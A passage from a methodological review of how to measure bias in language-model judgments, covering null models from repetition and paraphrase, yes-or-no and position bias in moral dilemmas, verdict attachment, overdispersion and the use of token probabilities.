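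Lukassen and colleagues argue that the excess can understate the effect of a cue but never overstate it, because a chance change can undo a change caused by the cue. Their argument assumes that chance changes verdicts as often with the cue as without it, which is false if the cue makes answers more erratic. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on each item without the cue, but gives the other verdict 20% of the time with it, and these changes favour A and B equally overall. The excess is 20 points, although the cue has only added noise.

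Sending the cued prompt twice as well helps with the near ties. Subtracting the average of the two repetition rates, instead of the first one alone, gives:

p + p′ − 2pp′ − p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′) = (p′ − p)²

This measure is zero only if the cue has no effect on the item. For the shift from 0.5 to 0.9, it is 0.16, whereas the excess was zero. It still doesn't show the direction of the shift, so a report should also include the signed shift.

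These limitations matter less for judges that almost always repeat their verdicts, because p is then close to 0 or 1. Six of the eight typed models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated only about 91%, so the excess may understate their bias more. Cues also tend to flip verdicts the judge was unsure of.

Real results also show why a signed measure is needed. When a fake citation appeared in the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had similar excesses of 13 and 12 points, but the citation raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts for that answer by 12 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 13. For position, Perplexity Decider had an excess of 8 points and a signed shift of about zero, so order changed some of its verdicts without favouring either position overall.

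Young and Matthews found a similar mismatch. Nemotron 3 Super had the highest flip rate, 43.8%, but its changes went almost equally in both directions. It rated the male version as less urgent in about 22.8% of pairs and the female version as less urgent in about 21.0% (calculated from the flip rate and the ratio of the two directions), a net difference of 1.8 points. Gemini 3 Flash flipped on only 11.7% of pairs, but its net difference was almost as large, 1.7 points, to the disadvantage of women.

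### Repetition and paraphrase as different null models

Comparing the effect of editing a cue with the variation across repeated runs tests whether the edit changes the answers at all. Comparing it with the effect of a paraphrase tests whether the edit changes them more than ordinary rewording would. An edit can easily change the answers, but no more than a paraphrase does.

Yang and colleagues compared edits with both paraphrases and repeated runs on MedPerturb, drawing ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers significantly more than repetition did. In only two of those 14, the edit also had a larger effect than the paraphrases on at least one measure. Uncertain language, for example, had a larger effect than repetition on every question in both models, but never a larger effect than the paraphrases.

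Part of this contrast may come from differences between the tests. The comparison with repetition used ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase tests used either token probabilities or the majority of three answers, and required more evidence. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the null model.

The right control depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know whether its system would treat a patient differently with "female" in the record, repeated runs are enough, because that difference matters to the patient even if rewording also changes the answer. If the claim is that the model is biased against women, changing the gender should have a larger effect than rewording, or one more consistent in direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% with the name, age and gender removed, close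 to a noise floor of 0.4%. Repeat noise therefore explains very little of the original rate, but the share due to general sensitivity to wording is unknown. The 2.15 to 1 ratio for DeepSeek V3.1 is better evidence of bias, since there is no obvious reason why rewording would disadvantage one gender so consistently.

### Whether paraphrases keep the meaning

One objection to the paraphrase control is that no rewording is perfectly neutral. In a medical case, a small change of emphasis can make a different diagnosis more plausible. The documentation of *perturber* (2026), a tool for generating altered prompts, describes free paraphrasing as confounded because it can also improve accuracy. Some answers that flip after a paraphrase may therefore be reasonable responses to a clearer question.

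Yang and colleagues accept this and reply that it makes their test conservative. Paraphrases that change the meaning flip more answers, so a real effect of gender must be larger to stand out. Bad paraphrases therefore don't undermine their positive findings, such as the one for biographies. The null results are weaker evidence, because bad paraphrases might partly explain them.

Researchers can also check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts with instructions to keep every fact, number and option. Of these, 262 passed checks for equivalent meaning, and a manual review of 50 found no changes in meaning. Four models showed no reliable shift on these paraphrases. Subasic and colleagues had three people judge whether each pair of their prompts asked for the same evaluation, and measured an average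 semantic similarity of 0.93 out of 1. The language models they used as judges still disagreed considerably across the paraphrases, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain all such flips. A similarity score is weaker evidence than a human check, because adding "not" to a long prompt can reverse its meaning while changing very little of the text.

Another control adds an irrelevant sentence instead of rewording the text. Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with the original plus the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The gender edits still had no significant effect. Colourful language flipped the smaller model's answers about home care more often than the added sentence did, by 26 percentage points. The difference from the paraphrase was 17 points. The added sentence is a weak control for an edit that typically changes half of the text.

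The paraphrases had the same problem to a lesser degree. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, GPT-5.2 came within the tolerance in only 43 of 196 cases and changed too little in the others. This may have inflated the result for colourful language, though half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

Edits that change the same number of tokens can also differ in importance. Replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" barely changes the meaning, while replacing "male" with "female" changes a fact about the patient. A change to an irrelevant fact might be a closer match. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* included candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models rated them as tied every time, as they did candidates who differed only in demographic group. Without this control, the ties could have looked like evidence that the models specifically ignore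 race and gender.

### Bias-inducing and neutral edits in surveys

Another kind of control comes from survey research, where decades of experiments show which edits to a question sway people and which do not. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues used this control on 2,578 pairs of questions, with five edits that sway people and three kinds of typing error that do not.

Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but typing errors still shifted its answers significantly for three of the five biases. Training on human feedback seemed to make this worse, as the neutral edits shifted answers 68% more on average in the Llama 2 chat models than in their base models. Subtracting the shift caused by typing errors from the shift caused by a leading question, instead of comparing each with zero, would have tested more directly whether the leading question had an effect beyond that of typing errors.

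In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) extended this approach to nine models and 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They asked each version of each question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Some edits changed the answer options, for example by reversing their order, in ways known to sway people. Others changed the question in supposedly neutral ways, through typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase.

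Rupprecht and colleagues call a model fully robust on a question if the distribution of its 25 answers is the same before and after the edit. By this standard, paraphrasing reduced robustness more than synonyms did in most models, and the two largest models were the most robust. They checked the paraphrases by hand but caution that the meaning may have shifted somewhat.

A model can easily fail this standard through repeat noise alone. If it picks one of two options 70% of the time, two sets of 25 answers to the same unedited question will have identical counts only about 12% of the time. The smaller models also varied more when the same prompt was repeated, so some of their apparent sensitivity to wording was probably repeat noise. A second set of 25 answers to the original question would have shown how much the counts vary without an edit.

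Their result for option order is firmer because all nine models favoured the last position, which random variation would not produce. Each model chose a given answer more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first, with increases from 5% to more than twentyfold. The models date from 2024, however, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in newer ones.

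## Separating the parts of a yes-or-no answer

A model can lean toward "yes" or "no" regardless of what the questions ask. If it tends to answer "no", and every question asks whether it approves of some sacrifice, it will appear to oppose sacrifices. Repeating or paraphrasing the questions won't reveal the mistake as long as "no" still means disapproval.

### Acquiescence and balanced keying

Questionnaire designers have long dealt with the opposite problem, *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in people.

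The usual remedy for acquiescence is balanced keying. The designer words half the statements so that agreeing indicates the trait, and the other half so that disagreeing does. Suppose a test contains "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", each rated from 1 to 5, and a person of average talkativeness adds a point to every answer. Both statements get a 4. The scorer reverses the second answer, turning the 4 into a 2, and the average is the correct 3. The raw answers average 4, and the one point above the midpoint measures the acquiescence. This only works if the two statements are true opposites.

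Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o, for acquiescence using questions about legal texts. Some prompts offered two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Others asked the model whether it agreed, or whether it disagreed, that the first option was right. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased toward answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

The published counts don't support this conclusion for the "disagree" question. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to that question with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral prompt, but "no, I don't disagree" means the first option. Balanced keying, which asks two opposite questions about each text, is a more direct test. A model with no bias toward either word should answer "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time overall. The share of "yes" answers was 49%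 for GPT-4o and 60% to 65% for the other four models, so those four leaned toward "yes" if anything. "Yes" also came first in all of these prompts, so the lean could equally be toward the first option.

### Yes-no bias in moral judgment

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models were biased toward answering "no" in moral dilemmas. Their first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the greater good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

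A model that answers "no" when asked whether to act may prefer inaction, or it may just tend to say "no". In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the phrasing of the question but kept the physical action the same. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so those models' decisions depended on the phrasing. The people showed no such bias. PsyPost reports that the same difference between models and people appeared in more naturalistic cases. According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues suspect that companies introduce the bias when they fine-tune models to behave well.

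These results show that the phrasing matters, but not which part of it. When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the answer "no" is at once a negative verdict, a particular word, and the last option listed. Any of these could make the model more likely to choose it.

### Crossing the question with the printed order

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) separated these three possibilities with a crossed design, which allows each factor's effect to be averaged over the others. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. In the first crossing, half of the prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and half asked whether it opposed the same action. Half listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first.

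Let p₊ be the chance that the model favours the action when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ the chance when "no" is. Then:

stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the form: b = p₊ − p₋

The stance and pull here are twice the stance and position effect defined earlier for reversing the options. A model that always says "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its pull is −1.

Suppose a model gives these answers to one dilemma:

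| Printed order | "Yes" to approve (p₊) | "No" to oppose (p₋) | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes first | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| No first | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

The average of the two pulls, −0.30, is the pull toward the word "no" wherever it appears. Half the difference between them, −0.20, is the pull due to position, in this case toward the last option. In the usual order, with "yes" first, they add up to −0.50. A researcher who asked only "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" would see 30% approval and conclude that the model opposes the action, even though it is slightly in favour.

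A strong pull also limits how large the measured stance can be. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the sizes of z and b can't add up to more than 1. If b is −0.9, z must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, however strongly the model would favour one side in another format.

### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

In this first crossing, the word "no" still always gives the negative verdict, so Huang added prompts that ask for a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and others that swap the letters' meanings. Crossing the letters with the verb and the printed order gives eight prompts per dilemma, from which Huang can calculate the separate effects of the verdict, the label and the position.

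The swap is necessary because letters can bias answers too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgments. They conclude that earlier findings on the subject do not hold up, because the way those studies presented the options biased the answers.

*Verdict attachment* is a tendency to affirm, or to deny, whatever the question proposes, regardless of the label that expresses the answer. It is the closest equivalent of acquiescence in people. A model with positive verdict attachment tends to say it approves of an action when asked if it approves, and that it opposes the same action when asked if it opposes it.

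### A visible bias and a hidden one

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google between June and August 2026. Varying the models' reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which Huang ran for a total of 1.35 million trials, all at a temperature of 1. Several Claude configurations refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

The table shows eight of the configurations. The contrast is b when "yes" is printed first, which equals the word pull plus the position pull, apart from rounding. Negative values mean a pull toward "no" or, for position, toward the last option. The final column comes from the prompts with letters.

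| Model and reasoning setting | Contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
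| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's contrast of −0.91 means that it said "yes" only about 5% of the time when "yes" came first. When "no" came first, it said "yes" about 26% of the time. A consistent model would have said "yes" half the time, because half of the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. When the answers were letters, Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was close to zero and it had a pull of 0.40 toward the letter B, so it was not drawn to negative verdicts as such.

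These figures for Sonnet 4.5 rest on incomplete data. The software could not read an answer in about a fifth of the model's yes-or-no replies, and only 43% of cases had the complete set of four prompts that the calculation needs. More than 90% of the unreadable replies came from prompts with "no" printed first. The size of the contrast is therefore more certain than how much of it comes from the word and how much from the position. The letter results cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

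GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite pattern. With letters, it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, a verdict attachment of +0.42. A researcher who balanced both the verb and the printed order would find pulls of −0.03 and −0.05, and would probably conclude that the model had no bias worth correcting. The attachment was similar with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so it doesn't depend on the letters. Sonnet 5's attachment, however, changed from +0.26 with letters to −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

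If these effects are additive, something must cancel Luna's verdict attachment in ordinary yes-or-no questions. The obvious candidate is a similarly strong pull toward the English word "no". A balanced questionnaire would then show almost no bias because the two large biases would offset each other.

### What more reasoning changed

Asking for more reasoning reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. GPT-5.4 mini's contrast, however, rose from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

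The contrast can also stay nearly the same while its parts change. Luna's contrast was −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 at the three levels of effort, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the effect of position from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the effect of the word at about −0.15.

Timing complicates the Sonnet 4.6 comparison, because Huang ran the maximum setting about two weeks after the others, while the model's behaviour was changing. Between June and August, one measure of its order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name and settings stayed the same. A measure of its approve-or-oppose contrast remained at −0.273 throughout. Anyone comparing results from different dates should therefore repeat some of the old prompts first.

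Models do not always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls and Luna produced none on 60.5%. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens and typically used 7. A finding that "low reasoning made no difference" would mean little for these models unless the researcher also reported how much reasoning each one did.

### Measuring the stance without a yes-or-no answer

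Balancing the forms removes the influences on the answer that a researcher has thought of. To check whether what remains is the model's stance, Huang measured the stance in two other ways.

The first was a graded rating, in which the model separately rated how acceptable an action and its alternative were. It did this in 24 forms, which combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings, both directions of the scale and both courses of action. The stance is the difference in acceptability, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Its typical spread across forms was 0.10 to 0.21, compared with a range of at least 1.35 between the most and least favoured dilemmas. Repeat noise made up only about 10% of the variance between forms in the median configuration.

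In the second method, the model answered in its own words, and two judge models separately recorded which course of action it chose. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. They never recorded opposite choices, and all 159 of their disagreements were about whether the response made a choice at all. Swapping the order of the options shown to the judges did not reverse any recorded choice. Huang also checked 120 of the hardest responses by hand and agreed with one judge on 88% of them and with the other on 78%. Nearly all of these disagreements were also about whether there was a choice.

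For the typical configuration, the free-text stance correlated at 0.87 across dilemmas with both the ratings and the balanced yes-or-no answers. The lowest correlation with the yes-or-no answers was 0.70, for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which is unsurprising when "no" leaves so little room for the stance to show. These correlations compare how each method ranks the dilemmas, so they would not detect a bias that shifted every dilemma by the same amount.

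Agreement between methods is most useful when a result looks like an error. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action almost completely acceptable (+0.99), while the other leading models averaged −0.67. Gemini gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when the scale was reversed, and it chose the same action in free text. Its rating seems to reflect an unusual stance, and there is no sign that the format produced it.

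### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are exact opposites

The calculation of b counts a "no" to both questions as bias. But someone with no opinion could honestly say that they neither approve of an action nor oppose it. If models often take this neutral position, part of their apparent bias toward "no" comes from reasonable answers.

Two of Huang's results count against this for Sonnet 4.5. It almost always chose a course of action when answering in free text, so it was rarely neutral about what to do. A neutral model should also keep giving the negative verdict when the answer options are letters instead of words, and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Neither result settles the matter, because a model can choose an action without approving of it.

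Huang also tested the assumption directly by repeating the yes-or-no and label experiments on three configurations with a different reversal. Huang asked two complete questions about complementary actions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping one verb. A "yes" to one question favoured the same course as a "no" to the other.

| Configuration | Contrast: verb swapped | Contrast: question rewritten | Verdict attachment: verb swapped | Verdict attachment: question rewritten |
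|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.94 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.96 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.35 | +0.42 | +0.13 |

The Claude models' pull toward "no" became slightly stronger, so it does not depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell by more than two-thirds, and its 95% interval now included zero. Luna therefore favors affirmative verdicts on approve-or-oppose questions, but may not on others.

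Luna's pull toward the word "no" moved at the same time, from −0.03 to −0.29, a shift close in size to the 0.30 drop in verdict attachment. A steady pull of a little over 0.4 toward "no" could explain this if the verdict attachment had been cancelling it and then stopped. The Chinese words for yes and no had almost no pull on Luna (+0.02), so any such pull must belong to the English word. Huang does not test this explanation.

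### Eighteen dilemmas, not 1.35 million trials

The number of trials makes these results look more precise than they are. All the trials for a configuration use the same few dilemmas, and a different set might give different averages. Huang therefore calculates the intervals by resampling the 18 dilemmas. For Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.58.

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow. In Huang's simulations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average and only 63% of the time in the worst case. The large effects are still reliable because they are several times their margins of error. Of the 276 reported pulls, 139 differ significantly from zero, far more than the 14 or so expected by chance. A pull of 0.03 whose interval just excludes zero is much less certain.

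The choice of dilemmas also matters because form has its largest effect on near ties, a pattern that Huang describes with a fitted response curve. A probe made up of easy cases would therefore show little bias in any model. One small test suggests that the averages can carry over to new material. On ten new dilemmas, half of them written for the study, Haiku 4.5 had a word pull of −0.49 and a position pull of −0.32, compared with −0.40 and −0.33 on the original set. Individual dilemmas differed widely, however, and predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word pull and 0.39 for the position pull.

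## What the distribution of answers shows

The same average can come from very different sets of answers. Suppose a probe has 20 yes-or-no items, a researcher samples ten answers to each, and 60% of the 200 answers are "yes". If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being yes, the number of yeses per item has a mean of 6 and a variance of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4. If the model always answers yes to twelve items and always no to the other eight, the mean is still 6, but twelve counts are 4 above it and eight are 6 below it, so the variance is (12 × 16 + 8 × 36)/20 = 24.

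Statisticians call variance beyond what one shared coin would produce *overdispersion*. Chance alone rarely produces much of it. If 20 items shared one coin, the variance would exceed 4 in fewer than one probe in 20.

The 60% is also a less reliable guide to other items when the answers are fixed. The researcher then has 20 independent observations instead of 200, so the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the shared coin.

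### The beta-binomial model

Real models usually fall between these extremes. The *beta-binomial model* gives each item its own chance of a yes, which it draws from a beta distribution (a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b). It then tosses a coin with that chance for each answer. The average chance of a yes is μ = a/(a + b), and two answers to the same item have a correlation of ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For N answers per item:

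variance of yes-counts = N × μ(1 − μ) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the example, with μ = 0.6 and N = 10. The last column is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), the number of answers to different items that would be as informative about the overall percentage as ten answers to one item.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of yes-counts | Items with ten identical answers, out of 20 | What ten answers are worth |
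|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared coin) | 2.4 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 (fixed answers) | 24 | 20 | 1 |

Outside AI, *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) applies the model to the number of girls per family. It finds that the chance of a girl varies slightly between families, with a mean of 0.484 and a standard deviation of 0.054, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

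Answers from language models are far more overdispersed. Wang models the accuracy of benchmark answers with a = p and b = 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy, which makes ρ equal to 0.5 at any level of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured ρ directly in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open models judge ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. On the set with as many right answers as wrong ones, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so for estimating a judge's overall error rate, ten judgments of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. For estimating how the judge treats that one item, the ten judgments are still ten independent observations.

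Treating repeated verdicts as independent can make a judge look much more accurate than it is. Zhang and Martinez tried to estimate error rates from verdict counts, without an answer key. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept the same bad answer ten times in a row about once in ten billion, so a method that assumes independence would classify such an answer as good. That method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. A beta-binomial version did better, but in simulations it also underestimated errors when the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.75 or higher.

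Overdispersion shows that items differ but not why. A model that always picks the first option produces the same two clusters of counts, at 0 and 10, if "yes" comes first on 12 of the 20 items. A researcher can account for known differences between items before looking for others. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) does this by predicting each question's success rate and fitting the beta-binomial model around that prediction. In Zhang and Martinez's data, the models' own ratings of item difficulty explained at most 35% of the extra variance.

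### Variation across repeats and across wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a model about one dilemma in ten wordings, ten times each, and gets 60 yeses. Each wording might give about six yeses, which would be repeat noise, or six wordings might always give yes and four always no, which would be form variation. The total is the same in both cases, but the variance in the number of yeses per wording would be about 2.4 in the first and 24 in the second.

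Pooling answers to different wordings of a question may make a model look undecided even when it gives a fixed answer to each wording. Repeating only one wording would make the same model look completely decided.

The second pattern seems to be common. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), another paper on the same 1.35 million trials as the yes-no study, reports that at a temperature of 1, the model gave the same rating every time for 40% of combinations of dilemma and form (9.5% to 78.5% across configurations). The ratings still varied between forms, mostly because of the framing of the question and the direction of the scale. The choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale accounted for only 2–3% of that variation.

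Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that Huang tested separately, is an extreme case. On a scale from −1 to +1, its measured stance had a spread of 0.345 between forms and a median spread of zero within a form. Averaging over forms would therefore have helped a great deal for this model, and averaging over repeats hardly at all.

### One peak, two peaks and a heavy middle

Repeated yes-or-no answers to a single prompt give only a percentage. A researcher can see the shape of a distribution by comparing percentages across items or wordings, or by having the model answer on a scale.

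If most items get between five and seven yeses out of ten, the distribution has one peak, which suggests that the model treats the items alike. It may have a mild preference that applies to all of them, or it may have no preference but a tendency to answer "yes". Reversing the question, as in balanced keying, distinguishes these explanations.

Language models are poor at choosing at random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3 returned only 42 when told to draw numbers uniformly from 1 to 100 without reasoning first. A model with no preference between two plans might likewise name the same one every time instead of splitting its answers evenly. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence of a preference until the researcher has also changed the plans' labels and order.

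Two peaks, with most items near 0 or 10 yeses, suggest that the model has settled answers that differ by item. A low temperature can produce the same pattern, because it turns near ties into almost fixed answers. Training can have a similar effect even at normal temperatures. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers with less likely tokens. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all of its probability on one first token, even though its answers were about as accurate when they started with any of the alternatives.

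A model's ratings of a single item can have two peaks. If it rates a lie 2 out of 10 in some runs and 8 in others, it may be interpreting the question in two ways, for instance as asking how honest the lie is or how kind. The average of 5 would then describe neither interpretation. Asking about honesty and kindness separately should give one peak for each. If both peaks remain, the model may be weighing conflicting considerations differently from run to run, and its written reasoning may show which ones.

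If most ratings fall near the middle, the model may be indifferent, or it may tend to choose the middle of any scale. Reversing the scale won't distinguish these explanations, because the midpoint stays where it is. Including some items with obvious answers can, since a model that rates those near the middle too is favoring the midpoint regardless of the question. A forced choice between two options also helps, because a model that has a preference but avoids extreme ratings should still choose consistently.

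A model can look consistent because it rates everything about the same, and Huang found one probable case. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B gave such similar ratings to all the dilemmas that its answers looked fairly consistent across forms, which Huang calls "the coherence of indifference". When the model reasoned first, its ratings spread out and moved closer to those of other models, with the shared variance rising from 22% to 69%. Its ratings without reasoning were therefore poor evidence that it had no preferences, though reasoning might also have created them.

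### Sampled answers and token probabilities

A researcher can sometimes read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of estimating them from samples. One call then returns the probability itself, while ten samples at 60% yes give an estimate with a standard error of 15 percentage points. One call can also distinguish 95% from 99%, which would take hundreds of samples.

When a model answers immediately, the frequencies of its sampled answers should match its token probabilities, because sampling at a temperature of 1 draws from exactly those probabilities. Huang checked this on the two open models by comparing the log-odds of the sampled answers with the log-odds of the token probabilities. The slope, which should be 1, was 1.00 for Nemotron and 1.11 for Qwen.

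First-token probabilities and written answers can disagree when the model does not begin with its answer. If its replies usually start with "I can't choose", for example, the probabilities of "A" and "B" as first tokens describe replies that the model rarely gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt and more biased toward particular options than the written answers were. The models tested are now old, but the problem will arise with any model that refuses or starts with an introduction.

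Reasoning causes a more basic disagreement, because the chance of A is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might write:

P(A) = sum over lines of reasoning r of P(r) × P(A given r)

Suppose 70% of a model's lines of reasoning lead to A and 30% to B, and the model then assigns 99.9% probability to the letter it reached. In any single run, the token probability of A is either 0.999 or 0.001, although the model's overall chance of answering A is about 0.7.

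*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) shows that a judge model's verdict can have a token probability near 1 and still change when the model is run elsewhere. Judge models explained their reasoning, then decided whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. For gpt-oss-120b, the verdict token had a median probability of 1.000 across 279 responses, and the lowest was 0.99998. When the same model ran on another company's servers, with the same prompts and always taking the most likely token, it gave a different verdict on 62 of the 279 cases. The token probability measured how likely the model was to repeat the conclusion it had already written in its reasoning.

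That certainty also didn't mean that the evidence was one-sided. When gpt-oss-120b gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu took cases where two other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, had made the same error, and asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. They answered yes in about two-thirds of these cases. They could evidently recognise the conflict, though this doesn't show that they did so while reaching the original verdict.

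Removing the reasoning makes the probabilities more informative, but it may change the judgment. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that gave scores without reasoning first had more spread-out score distributions and often performed better, especially when the final score was the mean of the distribution instead of the most likely score. That is a good reason to build a judge without reasoning, but removing the reasoning is not a good way to study a system whose users will see answers written after reasoning.

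Token probabilities can also vary between identical requests. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), two identical requests to grade a research article both returned a score of 3, but the probability of that score was 90% in one and 82% in the other. For models that answer directly, it is reasonable to use token probabilities for most items and check a few of them by sampling.

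### A response curve with two parameters

Huang's second paper explains why the pull of a form varies so much between dilemmas. After separating the pulls of the word and the position with the crossed design, Huang fitted a curve to each:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma according to its graded ratings, and m is the pull of the form, in the same units. The width of the transition is s, so the smaller s is, the more abruptly the model switches from one answer to the other as θ crosses zero. As before, p₊ is the chance that the model favours the action when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ is the chance that it does so when "no" stands for it.

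The table uses the same pull, m = 0.1, for two imaginary models. The gap is p₊ − p₋ in percentage points.

| Stance θ | p₊ (s = 0.1) | p₋ (s = 0.1) | Gap (s = 0.1) | Gap (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 5 |

For the first model, a probe made up of near ties would find a bias of 46 points, and a probe made up of dilemmas with a stance of 0.5 would find less than 2 points. The model is equally susceptible in both, with a log-odds gap of 2m/s = 2 in every row. Its answers to the decided dilemmas are *saturated*, meaning so close to 0% or 100% that a pull can hardly move them. With ten samples per form at a stance of 0.5, the model would usually give the same answer all 20 times, and the probe would not detect the pull.

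The width s depends on more than temperature. Huang ran every model at temperature 1, and the fitted values of s still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In the two open models, reasoning roughly halved s, from 0.270 to 0.145 for Qwen and from 0.295 to 0.129 for Nemotron.

The curve assumes that the form pulls equally hard in both directions, that every dilemma has the same m and s, and that the ratings measure the stance accurately. Huang used it to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's average pulls on the ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes-or-no answers. The predictions were off by 0.05 for the word and 0.06 for position. Reusing the averages from the original dilemmas would have given errors of 0.09 for the word and 0.01 for position, so the test gives little reason to prefer the curve for prediction. The curve is more useful for judging whether a set of dilemmas could have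 revealed a bias.

### Three readings of a near-zero effect

When a form seems to have no effect, the model may be *robust*, meaning that the form really has little pull on it. Huang's example is GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. It was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a pull would have been easy to see, and its fitted m was −0.03. But the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.09, so a pull as large as the one in the table remains possible. The result also covers only the word and the position, not this model's verdict attachment.

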